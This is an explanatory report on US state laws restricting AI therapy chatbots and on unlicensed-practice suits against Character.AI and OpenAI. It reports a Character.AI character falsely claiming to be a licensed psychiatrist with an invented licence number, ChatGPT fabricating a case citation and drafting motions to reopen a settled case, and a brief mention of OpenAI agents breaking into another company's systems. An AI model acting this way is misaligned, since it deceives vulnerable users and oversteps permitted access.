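|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts; therapeutic communication by AI; AI detection of emotions | Administration, notes, draft plans with approval | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials |
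| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Companies offering mental health services that no professional provides | HIPAA-compliant tools, including federally authorised software, with professional review and approval | Approved research |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts; AI making decisions or setting treatment plans | Administration, notes, therapeutic communication with established and consenting clients | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials, federally cleared tools, approved research |
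| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Offering AI therapy that no licensed professional provides; therapeutic communication by AI | Administration, notes, draft plans with approval | Approved research, federally authorised interventions |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Therapeutic communication by AI without the therapist's live participation; claims that AI provides psychotherapy | Administration, notes, data collection, draft plans with approval | Wellness tools, some federally regulated products, research, training |
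| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Systems programmed to provide mental health care; claims that AI can provide it; AI in direct care | Administration, including session notes | Self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | Uses that involve no such claim | The short law covers only claims |
| Utah | 7 May 2025 | Selling or sharing users' health information or inputs; targeting advertisements from inputs | Mental-health chatbots that disclose they are AI | A filed safety policy provides a defence |

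### Why the counts differ

Published lists disagree about how many states ban AI therapy because they count different kinds of law. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists every state in the table except Utah. Moen's survey counted six states in October 2026, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The survey comes from the maker of a wellness app and covers only laws that Moen could read in an official version.

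MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* listed five states in April, before most of this year's laws had passed. One was Idaho, which, like Tennessee, bars chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* adds Nebraska, which bars conversational AI services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care.

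Ten states appear on these lists. Only five (Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont) have a new law that bans companies from offering AI therapy without a professional. The other five regulate what companies claim, how therapists use AI, or how chatbots interact with users.

Some lists also disagree about dates. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start of Rhode Island's therapy law. According to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), the therapy law took effect on 22 June 2026, and a separate law on companion chatbots begins in January 2027. For Maine's law, Orrick gives a start date of 14 July, but the Maine Legislature set 29 July as the general start date for that session's non-emergency laws.

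### Colorado's law, clause by clause

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) has one section for anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy in the state and another, in consumer-protection law, for everyone. Neither section directly forbids a company to run a therapy chatbot if the company makes no misleading claims about it, though such a company might still break Colorado's older licensing laws. Becker's Behavioral Health describes the law as a prohibition on AI therapy chatbots, which is broader than the text.

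**Live participation.** A therapist may let AI take part in therapeutic communication only if therapist, client and AI are all interacting at the same time; reading the conversation afterwards is not enough. A couples' counsellor could have an AI suggest gentler ways to phrase a complaint during a session. Illinois would forbid this. The rule makes most unsupervised use impractical. If 25 clients each talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day, their therapist would have to join about 58 hours of conversation a week.

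The act allows AI to generate therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them, but it does not define an adequate review. A therapist who approves a dozen plans in two minutes might argue that this satisfies the act's wording, but a client injured by one of those plans could still sue for malpractice.

**Records and consent.** Therapists may use AI for administration, notes, tracking progress and collecting information such as mood ratings, but they must take responsibility for reviewing its output. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must receive written notice and give written consent. One consent covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use changes materially. A therapist cannot turn away a client who refuses, whereas under the national guidance for counselling boards, a client who opts out may have to find another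 counsellor. At first contact, therapists must also give clients written information about the law's limits on AI.

**Wellness tools.** The therapists' section doesn't apply to a therapist who uses or recommends tools for purposes such as journalling, mood monitoring, breathing exercises or therapeutic homework. The tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and it must conspicuously disclose that it is not a substitute for clinical care. The list also includes safety planning, which helps a person at risk of suicide decide in advance what to do in a crisis. This is a surprising exemption for wellness tools, because a bad plan could lead to someone's death.

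A similar exemption covers products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with approved uses that include behavioural health interventions, but again only if the products don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders. This looks almost self-defeating, because an app that the FDA has cleared to treat depression would not qualify, although it has passed more scrutiny than most journalling apps. The Rhode Island law exempts cleared tools without this restriction.

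The wording of an AI system's advertising, interface and outputs may not imply that its output comes from a licensed therapist, is endorsed by one or is equivalent to a therapist's services. Nobody may claim that the system provides psychotherapy, or that users' data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. Because the rule on wording covers outputs, a company that advertises carefully could still break it if its chatbot tells a user that it is a real therapist.

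The advertising section of Colorado's act does not make therapists liable for defects or failures attributable to an AI system's developer or deployer. *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, describes this as applying to the whole act, but the clause is limited to "this section" and isn't a general immunity. A therapist who ignores clear signs that a tool is giving dangerous advice can still be negligent.

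The clause also gives little assurance to a solo therapist who adopts a chatbot for clients, because that therapist may be the deployer, a term the act doesn't define. Developers may argue that the next sentence, under which consumer-protection law governs their liability for such defects, rules out other claims such as product liability. The wording isn't explicit enough to make that a strong argument, but Vermont's drafters avoided the dispute by expressly preserving other legal remedies.

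### Three products under Illinois and Colorado law

#### A general chatbot used for comfort

In Illinois, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would break the state's AI therapy law only if it provided or offered therapy, which the law defines as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. If a man told the chatbot about his divorce every night for a month and it responded with sympathy and practical suggestions, the developer could argue that it offers a general assistant and has never promised therapy.

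That answer should succeed if the chatbot offers ordinary comfort. It is weaker if the chatbot suggests a course of cognitive behavioural therapy and begins the first session, because it is then doing much of what a therapist does. The regulator could rely on the broad word "improve". Arguing that the user was at home would not help the developer, because the law requires a clinical or professional setting in its definition of therapeutic communication, not in its definition of therapy services.

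Colorado's rules for therapists don't apply to the developer, so the state's new act restricts what the company and the chatbot can claim. The chatbot can hold a sympathetic conversation, but it is illegal to promise that the conversation is as confidential as a therapy session.

#### A "wellness" app

Suppose a company sells a wellness app in Illinois with breathing exercises, a mood diary and an AI companion for anxious users. Calling it a wellness app doesn't determine whether the law allows it. The breathing exercises and diary fit the exemption for public self-help materials and educational resources that don't purport to offer therapy. The companion is harder to fit under that exemption because it responds to an individual user's anxiety and tries to reduce it. If the company advertises the companion as a treatment for panic disorder, the exemption doesn't cover it.

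The same app carries less legal risk in Colorado if it neither diagnoses nor treats disorders and displays the required disclosure. If the company adds a questionnaire that tells users they have major depression, the app loses the exemption. Losing the exemption wouldn't by itself breach the advertising section, because the state would still need to find a prohibited claim. A therapist who recommended the app would have a more immediate problem, because the restrictions on therapists' use of AI would apply again.

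#### A therapist's between-session bot

A therapist sees a client on Thursdays to treat her panic attacks and gives her a chatbot to use between sessions. On Sunday the client tells the chatbot she feels panicky in a supermarket, and it coaches her to stay until the fear subsides. The therapist reads the transcript on Monday.

Illinois forbids this arrangement because the bot was communicating therapeutically with a client. Neither her consent nor the Monday review changes that. Colorado also forbids it, because the therapist wasn't participating on Sunday. But Colorado would allow a more limited bot that reminded her to do her homework and logged her mood, as long as it didn't treat the panic disorder and included the disclosure.

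In Rhode Island, by contrast, the original bot could be lawful because the client has an established relationship with the therapist and can consent to its use. Vermont might also permit it if the law lets the therapist review and approve the programme as a whole. If the client used a general chatbot instead, none of the four states would require a therapist to read that conversation.

### California's veto

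California's legislature passed SB 903, a bill on AI in therapy, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The state already has AB 489, which covers AI that falsely implies it is licensed, and a law on companion chatbots. According to Moen, the chatbot law requires a notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. A therapy app that makes no false claim about a license, gives the notice and has a crisis procedure could satisfy both laws, which leaves California's older licensing law as the main legal basis for challenging the therapy itself.

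### Penalties and enforcement

Five of the eight laws had been in force for less than six months by early December 2026, which gave regulators little time to take a case from complaint to penalty. The laws also differ sharply in what they allow a regulator or an injured user to do.

| State | Sanction | Enforcer | Right to sue under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Civil penalty of at most $10,000 for each violation | The state's professional regulation department | Not under the act |
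| Vermont | Consumer-protection remedies; professional discipline | Attorney general; licensing bodies | Yes |
| Rhode Island | No specific penalty for the AI rules | Executive Office of Health and Human Services | None in the act |
| Maine | Unfair-trade remedies; professional discipline | Attorney general; licensing boards | Yes, according to BillTrack50 |
| Colorado | Consumer-protection remedies; professional discipline | Attorney general; licensing boards | Not stated in the act |
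| Nevada | Up to $15,000 per violation; professional discipline | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; licensing boards | None in the act |
| Tennessee | $5,000 per violation | State consumer-protection law | Yes |
| Utah | Up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection | None in the law |

The total fine a company could face depends on what counts as one violation, and Illinois doesn't specify whether that is the app, each user or each conversation. If an unlawful app has 1,000 users in the state, the maximum is $10,000 if the app counts as one violation and $10 million if each user does. The Illinois department must hold a hearing and set the penalty according to the harm and the circumstances, so a small company whose app hurt nobody should expect much less than the maximum. In Nevada, the health division has to sue to collect a penalty.

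Rhode Island has the weakest enforcement provisions. Its health office may investigate suspected violations, but the law's only stated penalties are for breaches of confidentiality. Orrick's *Rhode Island* suggests that a court order or the loss of a licence is probably also possible. Only the court order would affect an app company that employs no therapists.

Private suits could matter more than fines, particularly in Vermont and Tennessee, where users can sue without waiting for an official to act. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note*, though, predicted only a "minimal number" of new cases. That is plausible because a user whose chatbot gave bad advice still has to find out that the law was broken, show a loss and find a lawyer willing to take a small claim. Illinois clients can't sue under the AI act but could bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the act may help them show what the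 state expected of a therapist.

### Could the federal government override these laws?

No federal statute covered AI therapy in October 2026, according to Moen. The larger uncertainty is whether the federal government will stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

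An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to override the statute, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. State politicians have not seemed very worried. When Trump threatened states over AI laws, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored another Illinois AI bill, replied, "we're pretty independent", The Nevada Independent reported. Her bill passed with nearly unanimous support. AI therapy laws have also had support from both parties. Colorado's passed its final House vote 64 to 0, and Republican governors signed Nevada's and Tennessee's.

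If Congress overrode state laws that single out AI, Nevada's rules for AI providers would be easier to strike down than Illinois's law, because they apply to nobody else. Illinois forbids anyone to offer therapy without a licensed professional and mentions AI as only one of the means, so the state could argue that its general rule survived. Even a Congress that wanted to free AI developers from state rules might leave licensing alone, because states have regulated the professions for more than a century.

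A company with FDA clearance for software that treats depression could challenge the Illinois law on narrower grounds, arguing that the state has no right to keep the software from patients. Illinois might answer that it regulates who practises therapy and leaves the design of devices to the FDA. Rhode Island reduces the risk of this dispute by exempting cleared tools, and Vermont does so by letting professionals prescribe or recommend them.

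### Protection against access

The case for these laws is the usual case for licensing. A client in crisis can't easily judge whether a therapist is competent, so the state checks therapists before they start work and can remove those who prove dangerous. An app company without a licence has passed no such check. Vermont's stated purpose is to protect people from psychological harm, "including death by suicide". According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, a social services provider that testified for the state's bill warned of over-dependence on AI. Supporters can argue that a company should show its product is safe before offering it, without having to prove that chatbots do worse than therapists on average. The American Psychological Association has found that evidence of safety lacking.

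Critics reply that many people who use a chatbot can't find or afford a therapist. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could "prematurely deny residents access" to a safe and effective new treatment. One stated aim of the Illinois act was to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025), but that is a poor reason to deny help to people waiting for a therapist.

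Reason's argument assumes that the treatment works, which is disputed and which trials of therapy chatbots directly test. But the access objection doesn't depend on chatbots being as good as therapists. Suppose a ban closes a specialised app with 1,000 users. If 100 find a therapist, 300 give up on help and 600 move to a general chatbot, the ban helps only if the app was worse than that mix of outcomes. A badly designed app may well have been worse, but one with a tested crisis procedure and a clinician on call may not have been.

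The statutes will probably push users toward general chatbots. They most restrict companies that say they offer therapy, and least restrict companies whose products people use for therapy anyway. In Nevada, a developer that tests its product as a treatment for depression and publishes the results is easier to prosecute than one that avoids the subject. Companion-chatbot laws, which eleven states have by Moen's count, partly compensate for this. They require crisis referrals and a notice that the user is talking to AI, but not evidence that the conversations help.

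Research exemptions matter for the same reason. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont have them, so a university there can test whether a therapy chatbot works. The Illinois act has no such exemption. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres if it had ethical review, documented safety testing and real-time monitoring for crises, and if the AI only supplemented licensed care. That last condition would protect participants, but it would also prevent researchers from testing the chatbot on people without a therapist, the group the access objection is about.

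The objection is most persuasive against the limits on therapists. Illinois stops a therapist from choosing a chatbot for a client, explaining its faults and reading the transcripts, yet the client can still use a general chatbot that no clinician has checked. Rhode Island's rule makes better use of the therapist, but it needs a real penalty for companies that ignore it. Colorado could get most of the same benefit by accepting prompt review of conversations in low-risk cases while still requiring live participation for clients in danger.

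## Can a chatbot break the law by practising medicine or law without a licence?

A company with no licensed staff can still break the laws that reserve medicine and law for licence holders, even though it has no licence to lose. Those laws are much older than the statutes on AI therapy. In 2026 Pennsylvania used one against Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters that users create, and an insurer used another against OpenAI over legal help from ChatGPT. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on whether a chatbot can practise a profession.

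### What the statutes forbid

Licensing statutes usually forbid anyone without a licence to practise the profession, offer to practise it, or claim a title or status that belongs to its members. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids all three. An unlicensed man who sets his neighbour's broken arm is practising medicine unlawfully, even if he admits that he has no training. If he puts "M.D." on his door, he is unlawfully claiming a title, whether or not he has seen a patient.

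A chatbot isn't a "person" under the statutes, but states commonly define the term to include corporations, and plaintiffs sue the company. Courts have applied these laws to software before. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and filled in legal forms, was practising law without a licence. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about a website that prepared bankruptcy papers, because the software chose which of the debtor's property to claim as exempt and supplied the legal citations.

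It is harder to say whether a chatbot company "practises". The statutes define practice by professional tasks, such as diagnosing an illness or advising a client, on the assumption that somebody is exercising judgement for another person. The developers of the bankruptcy website wrote the rules it used to choose exemptions, so the legal judgement in its output was theirs. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule for reopening a settled insurance claim, and the user may have been the first person to read the answer. The company can argue that it supplied a tool and that the user did the legal work. Critics can reply that the company chose to sell a product that answers legal questions, and earns money when people use it for that.

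### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

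The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess if medication might help, and it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

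The board relies on section 422.38 of the Medical Practice Act, which lets it ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was injured. This matters because the only patient in the complaint was an investigator. The state wants an order to stop the company "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery" (Fortune, 2026). The Shapiro Administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued, and described the action as the first of its kind that a governor had announced.

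On the facts alleged, the false claim to a licence is much easier to prove than the practice of medicine. Emilie suggested a possible condition and offered an assessment, which could count as offering to practise, but it did not diagnose the investigator or prescribe anything. It also gave an invented licence number, and a person who gave a patient that number would plainly be posing as a doctor.

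Character.AI usually responds to complaints about its characters by saying that they are fictional and that a notice in each chat tells users so. It can also argue that users write the characters' descriptions. That argument is stronger for the words "Doctor of psychiatry", which a user may have typed, than for the licence number, which the company's own model generated during the conversation. The complaint accuses the company of "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor, and a court would still have to decide whether this amounts to practising medicine.

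The company has since filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it deals with its debts. The case was on Moen's list in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) in late October. When the company filed in October, it planned to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to WHP 580's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026).

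Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, as long as they are not collecting money. Pennsylvania's request for a court order should fall within that exception. The company may sell its chatbots before a court rules, which is a harder practical problem. A sale can free the buyer from many of the seller's old debts, but it does not permit the buyer to run characters that claim false licences, so the state could sue again over the characters' conduct under the new owner.

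Other companies' chatbots have also claimed to be licensed doctors. A month after the suit, the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's experiment on other sites, as White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*. It drew up a list of ten popular companion and role-playing services. A reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create a doctor, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when the reporter prompted them.

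That result shows how easily role-playing chatbots produce the evidence a licensing board needs, but not how often they mislead people. A user who has just typed "you are a doctor" knows they assigned the chatbot that role. This is less clear to a user who finds Emilie by searching for "psychiatry", and someone who is severely depressed may be unable to treat the conversation as a game.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

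The leading case on legal advice began with a disability claim. This account comes from Nippon Life's complaint (2026), which OpenAI disputes. Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover through her employer and claimed for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America paid her until November 2021, when it decided that she was no longer disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024. She gave up all claims over the policy in return for a payment, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

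A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the output said that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, arguing in part that they had pressed her into signing a blank signature page.

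The judge refused in February 2025, finding that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had begun a second case against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Across the two cases, Nippon lists about 90 motions, notices and other documents that it attributes to ChatGPT. In one, she demanded the names of people who had carried out surveillance for Nippon, to be provided within five days, in a case that had been closed for a year. In another, she cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina, but that court made no such decision. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it produced a summary and the same false citation.

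Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, making three claims. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders barring OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

**Interference with a contract.** Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. It says that OpenAI knew because she described the settlement in her chats, which the company monitors. The dates in Nippon's own complaint weaken the claim of inducement. Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, four days before she showed ChatGPT his reply. ChatGPT may have encouraged her and made the breach possible, but she already had the idea. Nippon also cites a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, against the game's rules. That program's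 maker sold it for this purpose, whereas ChatGPT has many lawful uses.

**Abuse of process** is the tort of using a legal procedure for an improper purpose, in this case allegedly revenge. Nippon accuses OpenAI of aiding Dela Torre's abuse. The subpoena in the closed case is good evidence that she misused the procedure, but the evidence that OpenAI knew of her motive is much weaker.

Nippon relies on Illinois's Attorney Act, under which no person may practise law without a licence from the state's supreme court. Illinois courts define practice to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients". If a human stranger had read the lawyer's letter, said it was wrong and drafted the motions, that definition would probably cover that work.

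Another Illinois statute, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, fits a company better because it bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Nippon did not plead it, as Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Pleading it would have avoided most of the argument about who counts as a person, though Nippon would still have had to show that ChatGPT's output was a legal service. The section of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes instead makes unlicensed practice a contempt of court. Nippon, which was never ChatGPT's client, also has to explain why that entitles it to damages.

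OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely text, not a person, so it can neither practise law nor have the knowledge that interference requires, according to *OpenAI* (Mealey's, 2026). It also argues that anyone harmed by bad motions should pursue the users who file them, according to *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (Law360, 2026). Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for what its tool does. It also pointed out to the judge that OpenAI had described its own agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal after they broke into another company's systems in July.

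Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, but the company can both praise ChatGPT for advancing access to justice and call it a mere predictor of words. A book of legal forms also advances access to justice without knowing or practising law. The better criticism is that OpenAI's argument focuses on what ChatGPT is, when the statute could apply to what OpenAI provides. Evidence that AI agents pursue goals doesn't help Nippon much either, because an agent's efforts to pass a test are weak evidence that OpenAI wanted a particular woman to break her settlement.

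The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Even if OpenAI wins, the ruling might not settle whether a chatbot can unlawfully practise law without a licence, because a judge could dismiss the licensing claim on the ground that Nippon is the wrong plaintiff or chose the wrong statute.

### Rules against false claims

Regulators can avoid arguments about what counts as a "person" or "practice" by challenging the claim that a chatbot is a professional. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, did this with DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal work. The final order, in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between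 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and stop advertising the service as equal to a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

The order left DoNotPay free to keep drafting letters and legal documents, and the FTC never had to decide whether that was the practice of law. In 2023, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a law firm's suit against DoNotPay over unlicensed practice because the firm could not show that the company had caused it any loss. Nippon, with its $300,000 in legal bills, is better placed to show a loss.

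California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the same approach to health care. Neither an AI system's advertising nor its functionality may imply that a licensed human is providing its care or advice. The rule on functionality matters most for chatbots, because a company can advertise honestly while its model generates a fake licence number. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so Emilie's answers would have broken the law several times in one conversation.

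AB 489 doesn't stop a chatbot that identifies itself as software from suggesting a diagnosis. Anyone challenging the advice itself has to rely on older law. A lawsuit reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on mental-health treatment.

New York's S7263 would go further than either by making a chatbot's owner liable for a substantive answer that would be a crime for an unlicensed human to give. A court would not have to decide whether software can practise, only whether a person would commit a crime by giving the same answer. Users could sue, and the owner could not avoid liability by telling them that they were talking to a machine. Legislators were advancing the bill when Nippon filed its suit, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

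The bill's weakness is that it would rely on the existing offences, which are vague. A company that cannot tell which answers would be a crime if a human gave them will either block most health and legal questions or risk being sued over any it answers.

### Is a disclaimer enough?

A firm can use a disclaimer to defend itself against an accusation of false claims if users see it and the chatbot doesn't contradict it. Character.AI displayed a notice, but its chatbot Emilie gave a licence number in reply to a direct question. A reasonable user might well believe that specific answer over the standing notice. If Emilie had replied that it was a fictional character with no licence, Pennsylvania would have had very little basis for a complaint.

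A disclaimer is a much weaker defence against an accusation of practising without a licence. A man who sets his neighbour's broken arm isn't excused by admitting that he has no licence, because the law protects patients from incompetence as well as deceit. Legislatures can choose to exempt products that carry a disclaimer. Months after the Quicken Family Lawyer ruling, Texas exempted legal software that conspicuously warns users that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. The Illinois statute that Nippon pleaded has no such exemption.

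OpenAI's terms are a different sort of disclaimer, because they put the duty on the user. Nippon says they have prohibited people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice since 29 October 2025. The Indiana Lawyer quotes a lawyer who thinks the change could help Nippon show that OpenAI knew of the problem earlier. It may help less than he expects, since federal rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove fault. The terms don't help OpenAI much either, because few users read them and a rule against asking for legal advice does little while ChatGPT still gives it. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that such terms only "shift blame", and that a real safeguard would be a system that refuses.

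### Where does information become advice?

OpenAI and Character.AI could also argue that their chatbots provide information, which anyone may publish. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a non-lawyer's bestseller that included legal forms with instructions, because the author had no personal relationship with readers and did not know their circumstances. Medical encyclopaedias are lawful for the same reason.

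A chatbot can cross that line within one conversation. If a user asks what "with prejudice" means, the answer is information. So is an explanation of the grounds on which federal courts reopen cases, even if the user plainly has a case in mind. But if the chatbot reads the user's settlement and advises her that she has grounds to reopen it, its answer depends on her facts, and she is likely to act on the answer. *Designed to Cross* draws the line at a tailored conclusion about a specific person's legal situation, and says ChatGPT crossed it when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong.

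When she asked whether her lawyer's letter was gaslighting, ChatGPT replied, according to Nippon, that the letter invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility. That reply was bad advice about a relationship, so it is less clearly legal practice than it looks. The legal arguments and draft motions that followed are stronger evidence, because courts have long counted preparing papers for a particular case as lawyers' work.

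Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, applies a test from the Minnesota case *Togstad*, under which a lawyer-client relationship begins when someone seeks and receives legal advice that a reasonable person would rely on. Under that test, a human who did what ChatGPT did would probably have been practising law. But *Togstad* concerned a lawyer, and its test was designed to determine what a professional owes the person who consulted them, not whether software is lawful.

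Tailoring also makes a chatbot useful. A tenant might photograph an eviction notice and ask when she must respond. A general answer would be that deadlines vary by state and type of notice, while a tailored answer would be that hers is Friday. The tailored answer is far more valuable if it is right and far more dangerous if it is wrong, but the line between information and advice doesn't depend on whether it is right. A refusal rule of the kind *Designed to Cross* proposes would have kept ChatGPT from drafting Dela Torre's motion, but it would also leave the tenant with only the general answer.

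Medicine also ranges from general information to individual advice. A list of the symptoms of depression is information, while telling someone "you have depression and should take sertraline" is diagnosis and treatment. Emilie's remark about depression falls between the two, which is another reason for Pennsylvania to base its case on the licence.

### Is the advice protected speech?

Chatbots only produce words, so their makers can argue that the First Amendment protects the advice. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in 2018, when it held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* that speech does not lose protection merely because the speaker is a professional. States may still regulate professional conduct, even when doing so incidentally burdens speech. For example, a surgeon's malpractice is conduct even if it includes bad advice about the operation.

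In March 2026, the Court applied this to therapy in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who treats clients only by talking to them, challenged a Colorado law against trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law as applied to her restricted speech according to its viewpoint, because it let counsellors affirm a young client's identity but not help the client change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much more demanding test.

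An AI company could cite *Chiles* to argue that talk therapy is speech and that a state cannot turn it into conduct by licensing it. The decision is less helpful against a licensing law itself, because Colorado had restricted which view a licensed counsellor could express, while a licensing law bars unlicensed speakers from giving professional advice whatever view it takes. Two of the justices in the majority wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question.

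*Upsolve v. James* deals with that question more directly. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers who are not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts, mainly on how to complete a one-page state form. The volunteers would have been practising law illegally, but in 2022 a federal judge barred New York from enforcing its law against the programme. The judge reasoned that the law restricted speech because of its content and probably failed the strictest constitutional test.

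In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned that order. It agreed that the volunteers' advice was speech, but held that the law depends on whether the speaker has a licence, not on what the speaker says. The law therefore has to pass only an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to apply that test. *Chiles* was decided six months later, so Upsolve can argue that the Second Circuit was too lenient, though New York can respond that *Chiles* concerned viewpoint rather than licensing.

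A general chatbot would probably do worse than Upsolve under the intermediate test. Upsolve had limited its volunteers to one form and one kind of case, trained them, and promised not to charge. A state could hardly show that it needed to ban such a program to protect anyone. The state has a better argument against a chatbot that will draft any motion for any court and sometimes cites invented cases.

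It is also unclear whether a model's output is anybody's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing an injury suit against Character.AI declined to hold at that early stage that it was, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right may be the better argument, because a ban on ChatGPT's legal answers would keep information from millions of people who asked for it, whether or not the model counts as a speaker.

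The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims, such as a false licence number, so the FTC's order, AB 489 and the part of Pennsylvania's case that concerns Emilie's credentials should withstand a constitutional challenge. The order Nippon wants, which would stop OpenAI from practising law anywhere in Illinois, is the most vulnerable to such a challenge. OpenAI could not tell from the order which answers were forbidden and would have to suppress a good deal of lawful information to be safe.

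### People who have no lawyer or doctor

According to Pierga, self-represented people began half of the new cases in federal appeal courts in 2025, many because they could not afford a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18 per cent of self-represented litigants' filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. The figure is an estimate because the software makes mistakes.

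Those litigants may represent themselves, and no licensing law stops them from using a book, a search engine or a chatbot to do so, but they remain responsible for what they file. Pierga reports that an appeal court in Missouri ordered one litigant to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and a federal court in Michigan fined a second one $2,900. In January 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois let a suspected offender off with a reminder that "Accuracy and honesty matter."

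Their conversations with a chatbot may also be less private than those with a lawyer. *Designed to Cross* describes two federal decisions from 10 February 2026. A judge in New York held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude were not confidential legal communications, partly because no lawyer had directed him to use it. A judge in Michigan held that a woman representing herself could keep her ChatGPT materials from her opponent, since she was acting as her own lawyer. Dela Torre's position would have changed when she dismissed her lawyer, so the letter she uploaded before then is at greater risk of disclosure than the motions she drafted afterwards.

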